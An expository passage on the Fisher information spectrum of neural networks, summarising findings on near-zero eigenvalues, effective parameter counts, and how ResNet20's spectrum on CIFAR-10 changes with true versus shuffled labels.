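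In neural networks, the architecture also contributes to the spread. Feder and colleagues trained a convolutional ReLU network with 7,154 parameters on MNIST, and report that the result supports earlier findings of many zero or near-zero eigenvalues. In their theory, such eigenvalues help explain why large networks can learn from few examples. Moving the parameters along a direction with a sufficiently small eigenvalue barely changes the predictions, so that direction hardly counts as a parameter. If k directions remain after excluding these, the expected excess loss on new data is about k/(2n) for n training samples, however many parameters the network has. Their proof assumes that the data come from a model the network can represent exactly.

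Bauer and colleagues tracked the Fisher spectrum of ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network with about 270,000 parameters, as it learned to classify CIFAR-10 perfectly. They estimated the softmax version of the Fisher matrix from 1,500 images, using the dual matrix. This estimate has at most 13,500 non-zero eigenvalues, and the other 95% of eigenvalues are zero because of the sample size. They found that the shape of the spectrum settled quickly as they added images.

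After training, the spectrum had a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, which is the number the theory predicts for untrained classifiers. It also had a long tail of smaller eigenvalues with density close to 1/λ, so there were about as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The tail formed during training, as the number of medium-sized eigenvalues fell and the number of small ones grew.

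To find out whether the images or the task caused this change, Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels so that they were unrelated to the images. The network still learned all the labels, but the spectrum moved in the opposite direction, with more medium and large eigenvalues and fewer of the very smallest. The images and architecture were unchanged, so the spectrum's shape after training depends on the labels too. The Fisher matrix at initialisation does not depend on the labels, so no theory of random weights could have predicted the difference.

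The softmax may explain part of this, since the Fisher eigenvalues shrink as a network becomes more confident. The eigenvalues can be estimated on images outside the training set, where a network that has memorised shuffled labels may be much less confident.
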